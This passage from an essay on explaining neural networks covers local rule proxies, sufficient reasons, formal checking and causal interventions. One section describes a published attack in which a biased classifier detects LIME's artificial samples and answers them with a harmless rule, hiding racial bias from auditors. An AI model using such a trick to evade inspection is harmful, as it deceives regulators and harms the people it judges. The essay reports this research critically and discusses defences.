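| Scop | 0.82 | 8 / 26 | 2 / 2 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Toxic | 0.93 | 12 / 42 | 2 / 3 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.24 |

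In the smaller neighbourhoods, rules with only one to three conditions reached a fidelity of 0.87 to 0.99, even though the networks had many inputs. Relevance changed the chosen explanation on six of the seven datasets. The exception was DssTox, where all conditions had the same relevance level, so relevance could not rank them. The effect was largest for the two datasets with four levels, and Srinivasan and colleagues conjecture that relevance generally has more influence when there are more levels.

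The fidelity figures are less impressive given the small number of neighbours, which averaged only 3 to 19 when k was 5. One molecule from Canc330 had 2,196 features, of which 397 were active. Suppose it had three neighbours, the average for that dataset. Each neighbour can lack at most five of the active features, so the molecule and its neighbours share at least 382. If the network gave all of them the same answer, any one of those 382 features would be a rule with perfect fidelity. Only a neighbour with a different answer narrows the choice much, because the rule must then include one of the few features that this neighbour lacks. Larger neighbourhoods are more likely to contain such neighbours, and fidelity was lower in them on every dataset.

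The cross-validation keeps the explained case out of the network's training data, but it doesn't remove this problem, because the experiment, as described, scores each rule on the same neighbours the program used to select it. A stricter test would check the rule on neighbours held out from that selection.

Srinivasan and colleagues consider the objection that fidelity was high because all the neighbours had the same class. They reply that the neighbourhoods were mixed, and that a difference of five features can be very substantial, since each feature may stand for the presence or absence of a whole chemical structure. The reply is convincing for Mut188, where the average ratio of positive to negative cases was 0.77. A model that always predicted "negative" would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the rules. The ratios for DssTox were 0.21 in the smaller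 neighbourhoods and 0.13 in the larger ones. If these ratios reflect the network's predictions, always predicting "negative" would score about 83 and 88 per cent respectively, while the rules scored 87 and 85 per cent.

### Three limits the designers acknowledge

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a readable proxy can match the network's predictions even when those predictions are wrong. In their results on Canc330, the rules agreed with the network on 99 per cent of the neighbours, but the network was right only 68 per cent of the time.

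Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that readable models can be incomprehensible, and they cite examples that Michie published in 1995. Their rule for the Canc330 molecule has five conditions. One requires a negative salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test, which a toxicologist can probably use. Another concerns the partial charges of two carbon atoms, which is harder to connect with cancer. The domain expert classified this molecule correctly when he saw the explanation, but this result covers only one expert and one molecule. They leave a proper test of comprehensibility for later work, and say that even an expert's ranking does not guarantee that the expert will understand the result.

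The last limit is that a rule lists features that go along with the network's answer in the neighbourhood, but does not establish that removing one would change the answer. Finding out requires counterfactual queries, such as running the network on the same molecule without the ring. Srinivasan and colleagues hesitate to rely on these because nobody knows how accurate the networks are on inputs very unlike their training data. That is a good reason for caution about causes in the world, but a weaker objection if we only want to know what changes the network's output, because even a wrong answer about an altered molecule shows what the network does. Srinivasan and colleagues hope that relevance will help indirectly, since conditions with no causal role should rank low, but this works only as far as the expert already knows the causes.

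### Other ways to fit a local rule

Several other groups modified LIME at around the same time. Rabold and colleagues (2018) combined it with Aleph, a program by Srinivasan that learns logical rules from examples. Aleph takes cases labelled with the network's answers and looks for a rule about how the parts of a case relate, for instance that one shape is to the left of another. The proxy can itself be a network if its parts are readable. Srinivasan (2022) used compositional relational machines in this way.

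Anchors, a 2018 method from the group that developed LIME, deals with the problem of the unstated neighbourhood. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the network gives the same answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, however the other features vary. The conditions state where the rule applies, so a user doesn't need to know a distance. Unlike a sufficient reason, which allows no exceptions, an anchor with a 95 per cent threshold allows up to 5 per cent, so a single exception doesn't refute it. To refute it, somebody has to sample enough cases to show that exceptions are more common than that, and the result depends on how the samples are generated.

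LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues (2018), generates neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters cases and keeps the most useful ones. It looks for neighbours on both sides of the network's decision because these narrow down the choice of rule. LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and extracts a rule for the answer and the changes that would reverse it. For a train this might be "eastbound, because it has a short closed car; it would be westbound if that car were open". The recipient could refute the second half by running the network once on the same train with that car open.

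### VisionLogic and the return of whole-network rules

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic explanation. Only 79 extract symbols from a trained network. Work of this kind seems to have levelled off since 2020, while designs that build symbols into the network or its training have become more common. The review also finds few studies with human subjects, so the gap that Srinivasan and colleagues left in 2019 remains largely open.

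*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a recent extraction method, VisionLogic, to networks that classify photographs. Photographs do not come with ready-made features like "has a short car", so VisionLogic takes its conditions from the network's last layer of neurons before the output. It sets a threshold for each neuron, based on correctly classified training images in which that neuron contributed most to the answer. Each neuron's condition is true of an image if the neuron's value reaches the threshold. The explanation for a single image is the list of conditions true of it.

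These conditions have no names at first. To find out what one of them responds to, VisionLogic covers part of the image with random noise and checks whether the condition switches from true to false. It then keeps only that part, replaces everything else with noise, and checks whether the condition is still true. People look at the regions that pass both tests in many images and name what they have in common. The result might be a rule such as "bird, because it has a beak and a claw". Covering the beak could refute the claim that the condition depends on that part of the image, and heat maps usually lack such a test. It doesn't show whether "beak" is the right name for what the condition responds to.

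VisionLogic also produces rules for whole classes. In principle, the rule for "bird" would join every combination of conditions found in the training images of birds, but such rules overfit. VisionLogic therefore ranks the conditions for each class by how often they occur, and chooses the class in which an image's conditions have the best average rank. This scoring scheme makes the predictions, and the logical rule is mainly a way of presenting it.

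Geng and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For one of the four networks, VisionLogic could account for 83.8 per cent of the images. It picked the correct class for 80.3 per cent of those, or 67.3 per cent of all images. Geng and colleagues say that this beats the original network, but the comparison is unfair if the network's score includes the images that VisionLogic could not handle. Agreement with the network matters more than accuracy when judging a proxy, and it was about five percentage points higher than accuracy because VisionLogic also reproduced some of the network's mistakes.

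Length is again a problem. For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the explanation for one image had 9.5 conditions on average, which a patient person could check. For the newer Swin Transformer, the average was 53.6. Explanations of a whole class averaged 567 conditions for ResNet-50 and 1,227 for the Swin Transformer.

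## Checking a symbolic model against the network's outputs

The fidelity figures for molecules and photographs measure how often a proxy agrees with its network on the cases tested. How well they apply to other cases depends on how the tested cases were chosen, and a rule can match a network on every nearby case without being useful. For some networks, we can prove that a rule holds for every input, but such proofs take a lot of computation and have other problems.

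### A network with three inputs

Take a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. It answers 1 when 2a + b + c is at least 2, and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is (1,1,1), where all three inputs are 1. Only eight inputs are possible:

| Input (a,b,c) | 2a + b + c | Answer | Places where it differs from (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
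| (0,1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the neighbourhood consists of the case itself and the three inputs that differ from it in one place. The network answers 1 for all four, so the rule "always 1" has a fidelity of 1.0. But that rule is false at (0,1,0), which is two changes away from the case. The rule "1 if a", which predicts 0 when a is 0, disagrees with the network about (0,1,1), so its fidelity is 0.75. Yet a = 1 guarantees an answer of 1, because it contributes 2 to the sum and b and c cannot lower the total.

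The worse rule gets the higher fidelity score for two reasons. The network outputs 1 for every input in the neighbourhood, so none of them could contradict "always 1". Also, "1 if a" loses fidelity for missing (0,1,1), where the network outputs 1 because of b and c, even if nobody claimed that a is the only way to get a 1.

The claim "always 1" is true and fully checked if we limit it to (1,1,1) and the inputs that differ from it in one place. Checking every neighbour is sometimes feasible for larger networks too. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, about 174,000 inputs differ from a given case in at most five places, and a computer can quickly run a small network on all of them. For a molecule with 2,196 features, the number of such inputs is more than 400 trillion, and many of them correspond to no possible molecule.

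### What a sample can establish

When there are too many inputs to check them all, we can draw some at random. Suppose we draw 300 inputs that meet a rule's conditions, and the network gives the predicted answer every time. If exceptions made up 1 per cent of such inputs, we would see none in 300 draws slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. So we can be fairly confident that exceptions make up less than 1 per cent, but we cannot conclude that there are none. The estimate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way.

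*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, makes the way of drawing inputs part of its definition of a rule's precision:

Precision(f, x, c, D) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), when z comes from D(z | c, x)

Here f is the network, x is the case, c is the rule's set of conditions, and D is the distribution that supplies altered cases z meeting those conditions. According to *MAnchors* (2025), a proposal for speeding up Anchors, the method searches for a rule that covers as many cases as possible while reaching a chosen precision τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for the chance that the sampled cases are unrepresentative.

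The choice of D can decide whether a rule passes. The rule "1 if b" has one exception in the three-input network: the network outputs 0 for (0,1,0). If b is held at 1 and a and c are each set by a fair coin toss, this exception is one of four equally likely cases, so the rule's precision is 0.75. If a and c are instead each 1 nine times out of ten, independently, the exception comes up on average once in a hundred draws, and the precision is 0.99. With a 95 per cent threshold, the rule fails under the first distribution and passes under the second.

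We can also check anchors against each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and bad loans, and generates anchors for all the validation cases. In every experiment, it finds pairs of anchors that overlap but give different answers. A model gives only one answer to each input, so where two conflicting anchors both apply, at least one is wrong. Both may still have a precision of 95 per cent, but a user who reads either one as a guarantee is misled.

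### Similar inputs, different explanations

If a proxy describes a network's behaviour around a case, then a proxy fitted to a nearly identical case ought to look much the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far this holds. Let e(x) be the list of weights that an explanation gives to the features of x. Their measure is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ close to x

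A large L means that a slight change to the input can change the explanation a great deal. They used an optimiser to look for the worst x′. For LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory, they limited the optimiser to 40 tries because both methods are slow. With so few tries, the search may miss the worst case, so the true instability could be greater than the measured value.

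Both methods were stable on a simple linear classifier. On a small neural network with two inputs, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations did, in LIME's case sometimes dramatically. Methods that calculate how the output responds to small changes in each input were generally more stable than methods like LIME, which only query the network. But one of these more stable methods, which produces heat maps, gave remarkably different maps for two photographs of a bull mastiff that look almost identical, to which the network gave probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307.

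An explanation may change because the network's reasons change. In the three-input network, (0,1,1) gets the answer 1 because of b and c together, while (1,0,1) gets it because of a. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola similarly note that an engineer debugging a network that responds to background noise may want an explanation that includes the noise. This defence is weaker for LIME, because its proxies are supposed to hold in a neighbourhood, and two sharply different proxies for almost the same neighbourhood can hardly both describe it well.

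Some of the variation comes from chance, because LIME's altered copies are random and two runs on the same case can disagree. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable version of LIME, proves that a certain number of samples is enough to bring the explanation's weights close to their final values. That number includes the factor 2⁴ᵈ, where d is the number of features, and for 20 features this factor is about 10²⁴. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice. The number grows with d because, if LIME switches features on and off at random, a typical copy differs from the case in half of them and receives very little weight in the fit. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) models the uncertainty of an explanation. This can warn a user that more samples might change the result, but not that the neighbourhood was badly chosen.

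### How the width can hide a feature

LIME's user has to choose how quickly the weights of the samples fall off with distance. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, call this setting the bandwidth, and they tested it on a function simple enough to know the right answer in advance:

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

The data had ten numerical features, of which only x₁ and x₂ affect f, and both matter equally. Each of the 20 runs used 10,000 samples. With a width of 1, LIME's weights were close to 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. So LIME found the right features but made one look almost three times as important as the other. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to about zero.

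This happens because LIME divides the range of each numerical feature into four boxes, and the proxy can use only whether a sample falls into the same box as the case. For this function, the weight of x₂ is the difference between the average output of samples inside the box and that of samples outside it, with closer samples counting for more. Because of x₂, the output is higher for samples below the box and lower for samples above it. At one particular width, these effects cancel out and the two averages are equal, so LIME gives x₂ a weight of zero, which would mean that x₂ makes no difference.

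Drawing more samples removes the random variation between runs but only brings the weight of x₂ closer to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the width. They also showed that the error in the proxy's prediction for the case itself generally does not shrink to zero.

Their analysis uses the distance between the original numbers, whereas LIME by default compares the boxes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) therefore studies the default version. For linear functions, LIME's weights are proportional to the true coefficients, and LIME ignores features that the function does not use. For models that divide the inputs into regions and give each region its own value, as decision trees do, LIME produces artefacts that can mislead. LIME now has many variants, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graphs, survival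 analysis and health risks over time.

### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME

A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial samples deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagine a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and expects a regulator to inspect it with these tools. They built such a classifier from three parts:

1. A biased rule, which looks only at race or gender.
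2. A harmless rule, which looks only at some other feature, such as an invented one that has no connection with race.
3. A detector, trained to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes.

If the detector labels an input as real, the classifier applies the biased rule, and otherwise it applies the harmless one. Most of LIME's samples are artificial, so most of the outputs it uses come from the harmless rule.

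Slack and colleagues tested this using data on reoffending by 6,172 defendants (COMPAS), crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The classifiers designed to fool LIME matched the biased rule on every test record. But LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important for all the defendants and communities, and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight on the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42.

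The proxies agreed with the classifier on the artificial records LIME had used, but it was a mistake to treat this agreement as evidence of how the classifier handled real defendants. Anyone who compared its answers for real defendants of different races would have seen the bias at once.

The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed LIME's distance measure or varied its width setting from a fifth of the default to slightly above it. It was somewhat less effective against SHAP. When the harmless rule used two invented features instead of one, the attack displaced race from first place for 67 per cent of the defendants and 71 per cent of the communities. The attack failed when the detector was poor, and race then reappeared in LIME's explanations. Realistic samples should therefore be a good defence, because the detector would have difficulty distinguishing them from real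 data. Srinivasan and colleagues have this advantage because they use real molecules as neighbours. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend both tools against the attack.

### Sufficient reasons

A proof avoids the choice of samples altogether. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, propose explaining an answer with a set of input values that guarantees it. Let v be the case, κ(x) the network's answer to an input x, and S a set of inputs. Then S is a sufficient reason for the answer κ(v) if

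for every possible x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

S is sufficient if changing the other inputs can't change the answer while the inputs in S keep their values from v. One assignment of values that agrees with v on S but gets a different answer refutes the claim that S is sufficient. The full set of inputs is always sufficient, so the interesting reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any input is removed. A minimal sufficient reason is usually called an abductive explanation.

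The three-input network's output for (1,1,1) has two minimal sufficient reasons, {a} and {b,c}. The minimal changes that reverse this output are {a,b} and {a,c}. Changing a and b gives (0,0,1), changing a and c gives (0,1,0), and the network outputs 0 for both. No single change reverses the output, and neither does changing b and c together.

Each of these two lists determines the other. A set "hits" a list of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. To hit both minimal sufficient reasons, {a} and {b,c}, a set must contain a and either b or c. The smallest such sets are {a,b} and {a,c}, which are the minimal changes. To hit both of those, a set must contain either a or both b and c. The smallest such sets are {a} and {b,c}, the minimal sufficient reasons.

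For any classifier, changing a set of inputs can reverse the answer exactly when the set includes at least one input from every sufficient reason. If the set leaves out a whole sufficient reason, those inputs stay fixed and guarantee the answer. If it includes an input from every sufficient reason, the remaining inputs contain no sufficient reason, so keeping them fixed does not guarantee the answer, and some change within the set must reverse it. By the same reasoning, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one input from every change that can reverse the answer. An explanation like LORE's, which gives a rule and the changes that would reverse the answer, therefore gives the same information twice if both lists are exact and complete.

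### How a solver searches for a counterexample

With eight possible inputs, we can read the sufficient reasons off a table. For larger networks, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into constraints and give them to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying all of them. One hidden unit of the small network for trains computes h₁ = max(0, 1.9c + 0.7t − 1.0). Its constraints are

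- 1.9c + 0.7t − 1.0 = h₁ − s, where h₁ ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then h₁ ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

The variable z is a 0/1 switch. When z is 0, s must be zero and h₁ equals the total on the left. When z is 1, h₁ must be zero and s equals the size of the negative total. To test a proposed reason, we add constraints that fix its inputs at their values and require a different answer. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the reason is sufficient.

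To find a minimal reason, the procedure starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping an input only if the solver finds a counterexample without it. In the (1,1,1) example, if the procedure tries a first, it drops a because b and c still guarantee the answer. The solver then finds the counterexample (0,0,1) without b and (0,1,0) without c, so both stay and the reason is {b,c}. If the procedure tries the inputs in the opposite order, it drops c and b, and the reason is {a}. Both reasons are correct, and which one the user receives depends only on the order.

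Finding the smallest reason requires a different procedure, which uses the connection between reasons and changes:

1. Propose the empty set. The solver finds the counterexample (0,1,0), which changes a and c, so the reason must contain a or c.
2. Propose a smallest set that meets this requirement, for instance {c}. The solver finds (0,0,1), which changes a and b, so the reason must also contain a or b.
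3. The smallest set that meets both requirements is {a}. The solver finds no counterexample, so {a} is sufficient, and no smaller set is.

A proof covers only what someone has translated into constraints or rules. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie fitted a decision tree to a network that diagnoses breast cancer, turned the tree into 14 rules, and built a second network that computes its predictions from those rules. The rules match the tree exactly, and the second network cannot depart from them. But the tree is a proxy for the original network, and they say that its relation to that network rests on measured fidelity. They then removed three rules because this raised accuracy from 89 to 92 per cent. The higher accuracy may benefit patients, but it does not show that the remaining rules describe the original network any better.

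### Checking Anchors and LIME with a solver

A solver can also check reasons that come from sampling. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for Anchors and LIME on five datasets. The models are boosted trees (collections of small decision trees whose scores are added) rather than neural networks. In one example, a very simple model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives as the reason that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins (the data record the viper as toothless). But the model classifies a toad in the same data as an amphibian, even though the toad has none of these things either. The solver found a reason that is sufficient: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

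On two of the datasets, more than 99 per cent of the Anchors explanations had a counterexample, and on another two, more than 80 per cent did. LIME's explanations more often contained unnecessary conditions, but neither tool was consistently better at avoiding counterexamples. Ignatiev and colleagues also used the solver to repair explanations, by adding conditions to those that were too general and removing conditions that were unnecessary. The solver took about as long as LIME or Anchors for these models.

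The numbers are less damaging than they sound, because anchors openly allow exceptions and the audit fails an anchor for a single one, even if the anchor is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The audit does refute a stronger description of the method by the designers of Anchors, quoted in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), which says that, given an anchor, "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". A user who takes that literally will expect a sufficient reason. According to the paper, a separate study estimated how common the exceptions were and found a significant likelihood of wrong predictions.

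### What a proof costs

Checking whether a reason is sufficient means searching for a counterexample, which is generally NP-complete for neural networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can always find one or rule it out quickly. Finding a minimal reason takes one such search for each input. Finding the smallest reason is harder, because the solver must show that every smaller set has a counterexample, and the number of searches grows exponentially in the worst case.

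The networks in the 2018 experiments had one hidden layer with 10, 15 or 20 units. On datasets with 9 to 32 features, the better of two types of solver found a minimal reason in less than a second on average. On three of the twelve datasets, it could not find the smallest reason for every case within half an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues expected more specialised solvers to cope with larger networks. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, by Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2026), still describes the computation these searches require as an obstacle for realistic image tasks. The July 2026 review by Stan and colleagues lists scalable formal reasoning with foundation models, the very large networks behind today's chatbots, among the open problems. For networks of that size, sampling remains the practical option.

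Sufficient reasons can also be too long to read. On the smaller datasets, a minimal reason contained about 60 per cent of the features on average, and in some cases the solver could not remove any. Ignatiev and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in images of 784 pixels. Finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds on average, and the reason contained 64 per cent of the pixels, or roughly 500. When the procedure tried to remove pixels starting from the top left, it mostly kept pixels at the bottom of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that such a reason is logically perfect but gives a person no reasonable hint why the image is a 1. They obtained more natural-looking reasons by trying to remove the pixels far from the centre first. Soria and colleagues argue that explanations for people should not be stated in pixels at all,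 and they prove reasons stated in terms of learned prototypes instead.

A short reason can be a poor one. For the voting record of one Republican member of Congress, the smallest sufficient reason for a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model, contained 9 of the 16 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained minimal reasons of three to five votes. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But a short reason shows only that a few votes are enough to fix this model's answer, and those votes may be poor evidence of party membership.

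A solver's counterexamples, like LIME's samples, may be impossible cases. Because a reason must hold for every input, it may need a condition that serves only to exclude an impossible case. Suppose that in the three-input network b is never 1 unless a or c is also 1. Then (0,1,0) cannot occur, and b alone is a sufficient reason for the answer to (1,1,1), where we previously needed both b and c. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) deals with background knowledge of this kind. The guarantee then depends on the background knowledge being right, and a real case of (0,1,0) would refute it.

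### Weaker guarantees

Reasons can be shorter if they allow some exceptions. Counting the exceptions exactly, instead of estimating their share from a sample, avoids sampling error. In the three-input network, four inputs have b = 1 and the network outputs 1 for three of them, so "1 if b" holds for exactly 75 per cent of those inputs. But an exact count usually treats all inputs as equally common, and if they are not, the percentage can be far from the share of real cases in which the reason holds.

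Another way is to require the guarantee only near the case. For a distance limit k, the definition becomes

for every x that differs from v in at most k inputs: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Now only changes to k or fewer inputs can refute the reason. With a limit of 1, the answer to (1,1,1) needs no conditions, because no single change reverses it. This is the rule "always 1" again, but restricted to a stated neighbourhood. With a limit of 2, changing {a,b} or {a,c} reverses the answer, so the minimal reasons are again {a} and {b,c}. For inputs that are measurements, we can instead limit how far each value may move. Soria and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that similarly restricts the free inputs.

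## Whether a symbolic model gives the network's own reasons

Even a proof that a rule matches a network on every possible input is only a proof about the network's outputs. It is tempting to infer from such agreement how the network arrived at its answers. The inference has four steps:

1. The proxy gave the same answer as the network in every case that somebody tried.
2. So it would give the same answer in every case that matters.
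3. Two systems that give the same answers arrive at them in the same way.
4. So the proxy's reason is the network's reason.

Step 2 generalises from a sample. This may be reasonable, and a solver can sometimes prove that the generalisation holds. Step 3 is false however many cases agree, because two programs can always give the same answers and still compute them differently. For example, one program can add three numbers by starting with the first two, and another by starting with the last two. The small train network and Theory A are another such pair.

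### Rudin's objection to proxies

Step 3 can lead to serious accusations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in her datasets, so a proxy could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that people will be arrested because they are black. That rule would misdescribe how the model makes its predictions, because the model doesn't use race.

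Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica may have mistaken a proxy's features for the original model's when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and accused the tool of depending on race. COMPAS is proprietary, and Rudin says it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS gives black defendants harsher scores, that could still be unjust whichever features it uses, but this is a claim about the tool's outputs and needs different evidence. Rudin suggests calling such proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

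Rudin argues that a proxy's explanation is wrong wherever the proxy disagrees with the network, and that if the two always agree, we can make predictions with the proxy and no longer need the network. She therefore recommends using readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and says that they are often nearly as accurate when the data have meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

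The dilemma is a strong objection to a proxy for a whole network, but a local rule is only meant to cover some inputs. In the three-input network, "1 because a = 1" is right for every input where a is 1 and doesn't apply to the others. The rule is incomplete but not wrong, and it can't replace the network because other inputs need other rules. Rudin also argues that if a proxy agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and users can't trust any of them. But a user can run both on their own case and discard the explanation if the answers differ. This only checks the answers, so the proxy may still reach the same answer as the network for a different reason.

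Auditors such as regulators and journalists can also reply that they can't replace a network somebody else built and have to investigate the one in use. That is a good reason to study the network's outputs, but a weak reason to use a proxy, since proxies can be manipulated and auditors can often compare the outputs directly.

The reply I find most convincing is that proxies can help scientists make discoveries. A network may have picked up a regularity that nobody knew about, and a proxy can turn it into a hypothesis for scientists to test. It then hardly matters whether the hypothesis was the network's reason, because the scientists are testing a claim about the world. Rudin herself accepts that unreadable models can help in discovering knowledge, for example by showing what accuracy is achievable, though she doesn't regard them as the final goal of knowledge discovery.

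None of these replies supports step 3. Rudin's advice is hard to apply to language models because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same tasks.

### Simplified models that stop matching

Step 2 can fail even for a proxy made out of the network itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified attention in small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and left the rest of each network unchanged. Attention moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An attention head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each earlier position. Both are lists of numbers, and the head takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

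The networks had to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After training on 200,000 strings, they were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and almost perfect on unfamiliar patterns. On strings with deeper nesting, they got about 75 per cent right.

Friedman and colleagues then reduced the keys and queries in the second layer to the few directions that account for most of their variation. With four dimensions left, the simplified model matched nearly 100 per cent of the network's predictions on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the network's, which were still almost all correct. The simplified model seems to have kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network relies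 on when the pattern is new.

A proxy can also perform better than the network. In another version of the proxy, each position attended only to its single best match. This version matched the network except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better, so an engineer who studied only this proxy would overestimate the network.

The problem also appeared in somewhat larger networks that complete computer code. They had learned from Java functions, and Friedman and colleagues tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that helps to repeat words from earlier in the function. When this head was simplified, the model agreed with the original network on 75 per cent of such words in Java and on as few as 61 per cent in the unfamiliar languages, counting only words that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was not noticeably lower on more deeply nested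 Java code.

One likely cause is that this sort of simplification keeps whatever varies most, while a network may also depend on features it represents weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this on a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two dimensions of the network's internal values was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance with fewer than four.

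For a clinician, this means that high fidelity on typical patients says little about the proxy's reliability for an unusual one.

### Copying a value from one run into another

To test step 3, we have to look inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that the network computes x + y, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds z. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the network stores y + z there and then adds x. Both hypotheses predict the same output for all 1,000 possible inputs.

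An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of the network into another, and it can separate the two hypotheses:

1. Run the network on (4,5,9) and record the value at the place in question.
2. Start a run on (1,2,3), for which the output would normally be 6.
3. Replace the value at that place with the recorded one, and let the network finish.

If the value stands for x + y, the network adds 4 + 5 from the first run to 3 from the second and outputs 12. If the value stands for y + z, the network adds 5 + 9 from the first run to 1 from the second and outputs 15.

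The choice of numbers matters. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method by copying from (4,5,6), for which both hypotheses predict 12. Copying from (4,5,9) separates them, but an output of 12 still doesn't prove that the value stands for x + y, because a place that holds only z would also produce 12. If we copy from (4,6,9), each possibility in the table gives a different output:

| What the copied value stands for | Copied from (4,5,6) | Copied from (4,5,9) | Copied from (4,6,9) |
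|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues don't rely on a single pair of inputs. They start with an algorithm that might describe the network, and with an alignment, which matches each internal variable S of the algorithm to a place L in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every S and its matching L,

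C(a; S ← a′) = N(a; L ← a′) for all inputs a and a′

Here C(a; S ← a′) is the algorithm's output for input a when S has the value it would take for input a′. N(a; L ← a′) is the network's output for a after we copy in the value L takes for a′. For the adding network, there are a million pairs of inputs to check for each variable, and one mismatch refutes the claim. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the underlying idea that having a certain causal structure means that certain statements about what would happen under interventions are true.

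The small train network fails such a test. For a train with a triangular load but no short closed car, its first hidden unit, h₁, is 0 and h₂ is 1.3. If h₁ stood for "has a short closed car", then replacing its value with 0.9, copied from a train with a short closed car and no triangular load, would make the network answer "eastbound". But the output is 1.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.3 = −0.18, so the network still answers "westbound". Copying both hidden values would produce "eastbound", but this would not show what either unit stands for, because the output depends only on those two values and must then equal the other train's output.

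Copying tests can show whether a network uses a piece of information, while probes only detect that the information is present. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that the network never uses. An interchange intervention there would leave the output unchanged.

The method was tested on networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not", and a known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A network based on BERT got 88 per cent of the test cases right, and interventions showed that it partly implements the algorithm. An older type of network got 46 per cent right and implemented none of the algorithm.

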